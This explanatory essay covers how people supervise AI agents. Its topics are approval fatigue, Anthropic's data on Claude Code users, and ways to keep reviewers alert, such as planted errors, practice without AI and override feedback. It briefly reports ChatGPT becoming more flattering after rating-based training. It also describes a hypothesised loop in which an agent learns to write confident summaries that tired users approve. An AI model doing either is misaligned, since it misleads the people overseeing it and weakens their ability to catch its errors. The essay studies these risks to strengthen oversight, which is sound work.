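An AI agent acts as well as predicts. It carries out a task in a series of steps, such as searching files, writing code and running it, so its user may have to judge hundreds of small actions instead of one answer. If each of 100 steps has an independent 1% chance of a harmful mistake, 63% of tasks will contain at least one such mistake.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that agents weaken the people who are meant to oversee them. In their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument goes roughly as follows:

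1. An agent keeps asking for permission, and the user gets tired and approves requests without reading them.
2. It produces plans, explanations and results faster than the user can review them, so the user looks for shortcuts. Experienced programmers, for example, may assume that the agent will do what its plan describes, or that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. The user does less of the work personally, loses practice and loses track of what the agent is doing. This leaves the user badly prepared for the rare moment when the agent needs to be stopped.
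4. If the developer trains the agent on users' approvals, the agent may learn to produce confident summaries that tired people approve, and oversight gets weaker still.

Step 1 is plausible, since Skitka's students followed many wrong instructions even though they could have checked them by glancing at a gauge. Step 3 is less certain and relies partly on the Polish colonoscopy study and similar research. Mitchell and colleagues present step 4 as a possible feedback loop that they have not observed. Something similar happened when OpenAI used people's ratings in training and ChatGPT became more flattering, though ChatGPT was answering questions, not asking for permission to act.

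One objection is that people will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise during the task. They also think agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. Another objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but doubt that a tired user would read them.

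An agent's speed also makes it harder to supervise. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that an emergency stop or a return to an earlier state may not work if the agent has already done something irreversible. Close supervision is also expensive and removes much of the reason for using an agent, which is that it can work alone.

### Fewer approvals and more interruptions

In February 2026, Anthropic published data on how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can let the agent proceed without asking. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that new users let it do so throughout about 20% of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience throughout over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions,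 according to the summary on jc-aiwiki.

CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reproduces Anthropic's interpretation that experienced users stop reviewing every action and intervene only when needed. This could be a better way to supervise. Suppose a programmer has ten minutes to supervise a task with 100 steps. If she approves every step, she has six seconds for each. If she lets 95 routine steps run and the agent pauses before the five that delete files, spend money or send data elsewhere, she has two minutes for each of those.

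But the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users are more watchful. A user who is asked to approve each action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, but once she turns approvals off, she can stop it only by interrupting. She would then interrupt more often even if she paid the same attention as before. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which go wrong more often. And people who reach 750 sessions may have been more skilled or more trusting from the start.

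The fall in approvals is equally weak evidence of negligence. Anthropic notes in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), in the copy posted by The Greek Courier, that some users may just be changing a default setting to suit their preferences. Resilient Cyber reports that people approve 93% of an agent's requests for permission. Whether that is too many depends on how many of the requests were sound.

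To settle the question, researchers would need to know how many harmful actions users stopped in time, how many they missed, and how often they interrupted an agent that was doing well. Until someone measures this, it seems reasonable to let an agent run when its work is easy to test and undo, such as drafting code in a separate copy of a project. Letting it run is much harder to justify when it can delete the only copy of a database, because an interruption would come too late.

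### What could help people notice

Planting errors can show whether people are still paying attention. Airport security software can add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag, then tell the screener that it was a test. Mitchell and colleagues propose, but don't test, a similar method for AI agents, with a break or retraining for people who miss too many errors.

Planting errors would also let an employer measure what share of errors a reviewer catches, which is rarely possible otherwise. Two planted errors a week would add up to about 100 a year, enough to estimate that share to within about ten percentage points.

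Telling the reviewer immediately that an error was planted should limit the distrust that Bainbridge feared, and it lets the employer withdraw the error before it affects anyone. A more basic weakness is that planted errors only test whether people catch individual mistakes, so a reviewer could catch every planted error and still not notice that the model's own mistakes had doubled.

Practice without the AI might preserve the skill people need to notice that it is failing. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work or simulation with the AI off, and separate audits of doctors' performance with and without it. *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (Di Santi and Florida, 2026) proposes a measure for such audits, the change in a person's unaided performance divided by the time between two tests. A fall from 28.4% to 22.4% over three months would be a drift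 of −2 percentage points a month. Di Santi and Florida have tried their measures only in a computer simulation.

In the Polish study, the doctors still did 648 of the 1,382 colonoscopies (47%) without the AI after it was introduced, which is far more practice than most hospitals would schedule. If the AI caused the fall in detection, this much practice didn't prevent it. Practice may work better if doctors also find out what they missed, for example by watching a recording of the examination afterwards with the AI's markings added.

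Feedback on past overrides would help people decide whether they or the model had got worse. In the earlier example, the doctor is right in 31% of her disagreements with an AI that is 90% accurate, and in 73% if its accuracy falls to 60%. If she learned how each disagreement turned out, roughly ten would usually be enough to reveal the change. The quiz players discussed earlier became much better at choosing between two AIs as they gained experience, which suggests that people can learn from such feedback. But none of the studies discussed here has tested whether this feedback helps people notice that a model is getting worse.

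Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking overrides for another reason, which is to detect when a reviewer may have stopped checking the model's outputs. The signs are that she disagrees with the model less and less often, or spends less time on each case while approving just as many. They warn that an employer could use such records to judge staff, who might then override a few outputs just to look careful. An employer could reduce this risk by giving reviewers their own results and showing managers only totals.

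The simplest remedy may be to let staff report faults to a named person who has to respond. An organisation can learn of a fault even if most of its staff miss it. If each person has a 12.5% chance of mentioning it unprompted, as in the heart-sound study, and they notice independently, the chance that at least one of ten colleagues will mention it is 74%. If each person's chance is 37.5% when asked directly, the chance that at least one will mention it rises to 99%. A hospital could therefore learn a lot by asking its staff every month whether the model seems to have changed.

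Some reports will be false alarms. If 2% of 100 nurses wrongly report a decline each month, somebody has to investigate two false reports a month. That takes little work if the person who receives them can compare recent outputs with the model's baseline. Anthropic's experience with complaints about Claude suggests that investigating reports is harder for a larger company.

None of the studies discussed here tests a reporting channel either, but the hotline shows how one might have worked. Supervisors had to approve any worker's decision against a "mandatory" investigation, so they could see many of the cases in which the score didn't fit the family's records. If they had asked workers to note their reasons and sent the notes to whoever maintained the tool, repeated notes about missing family history could have led that person to the faulty database searches.
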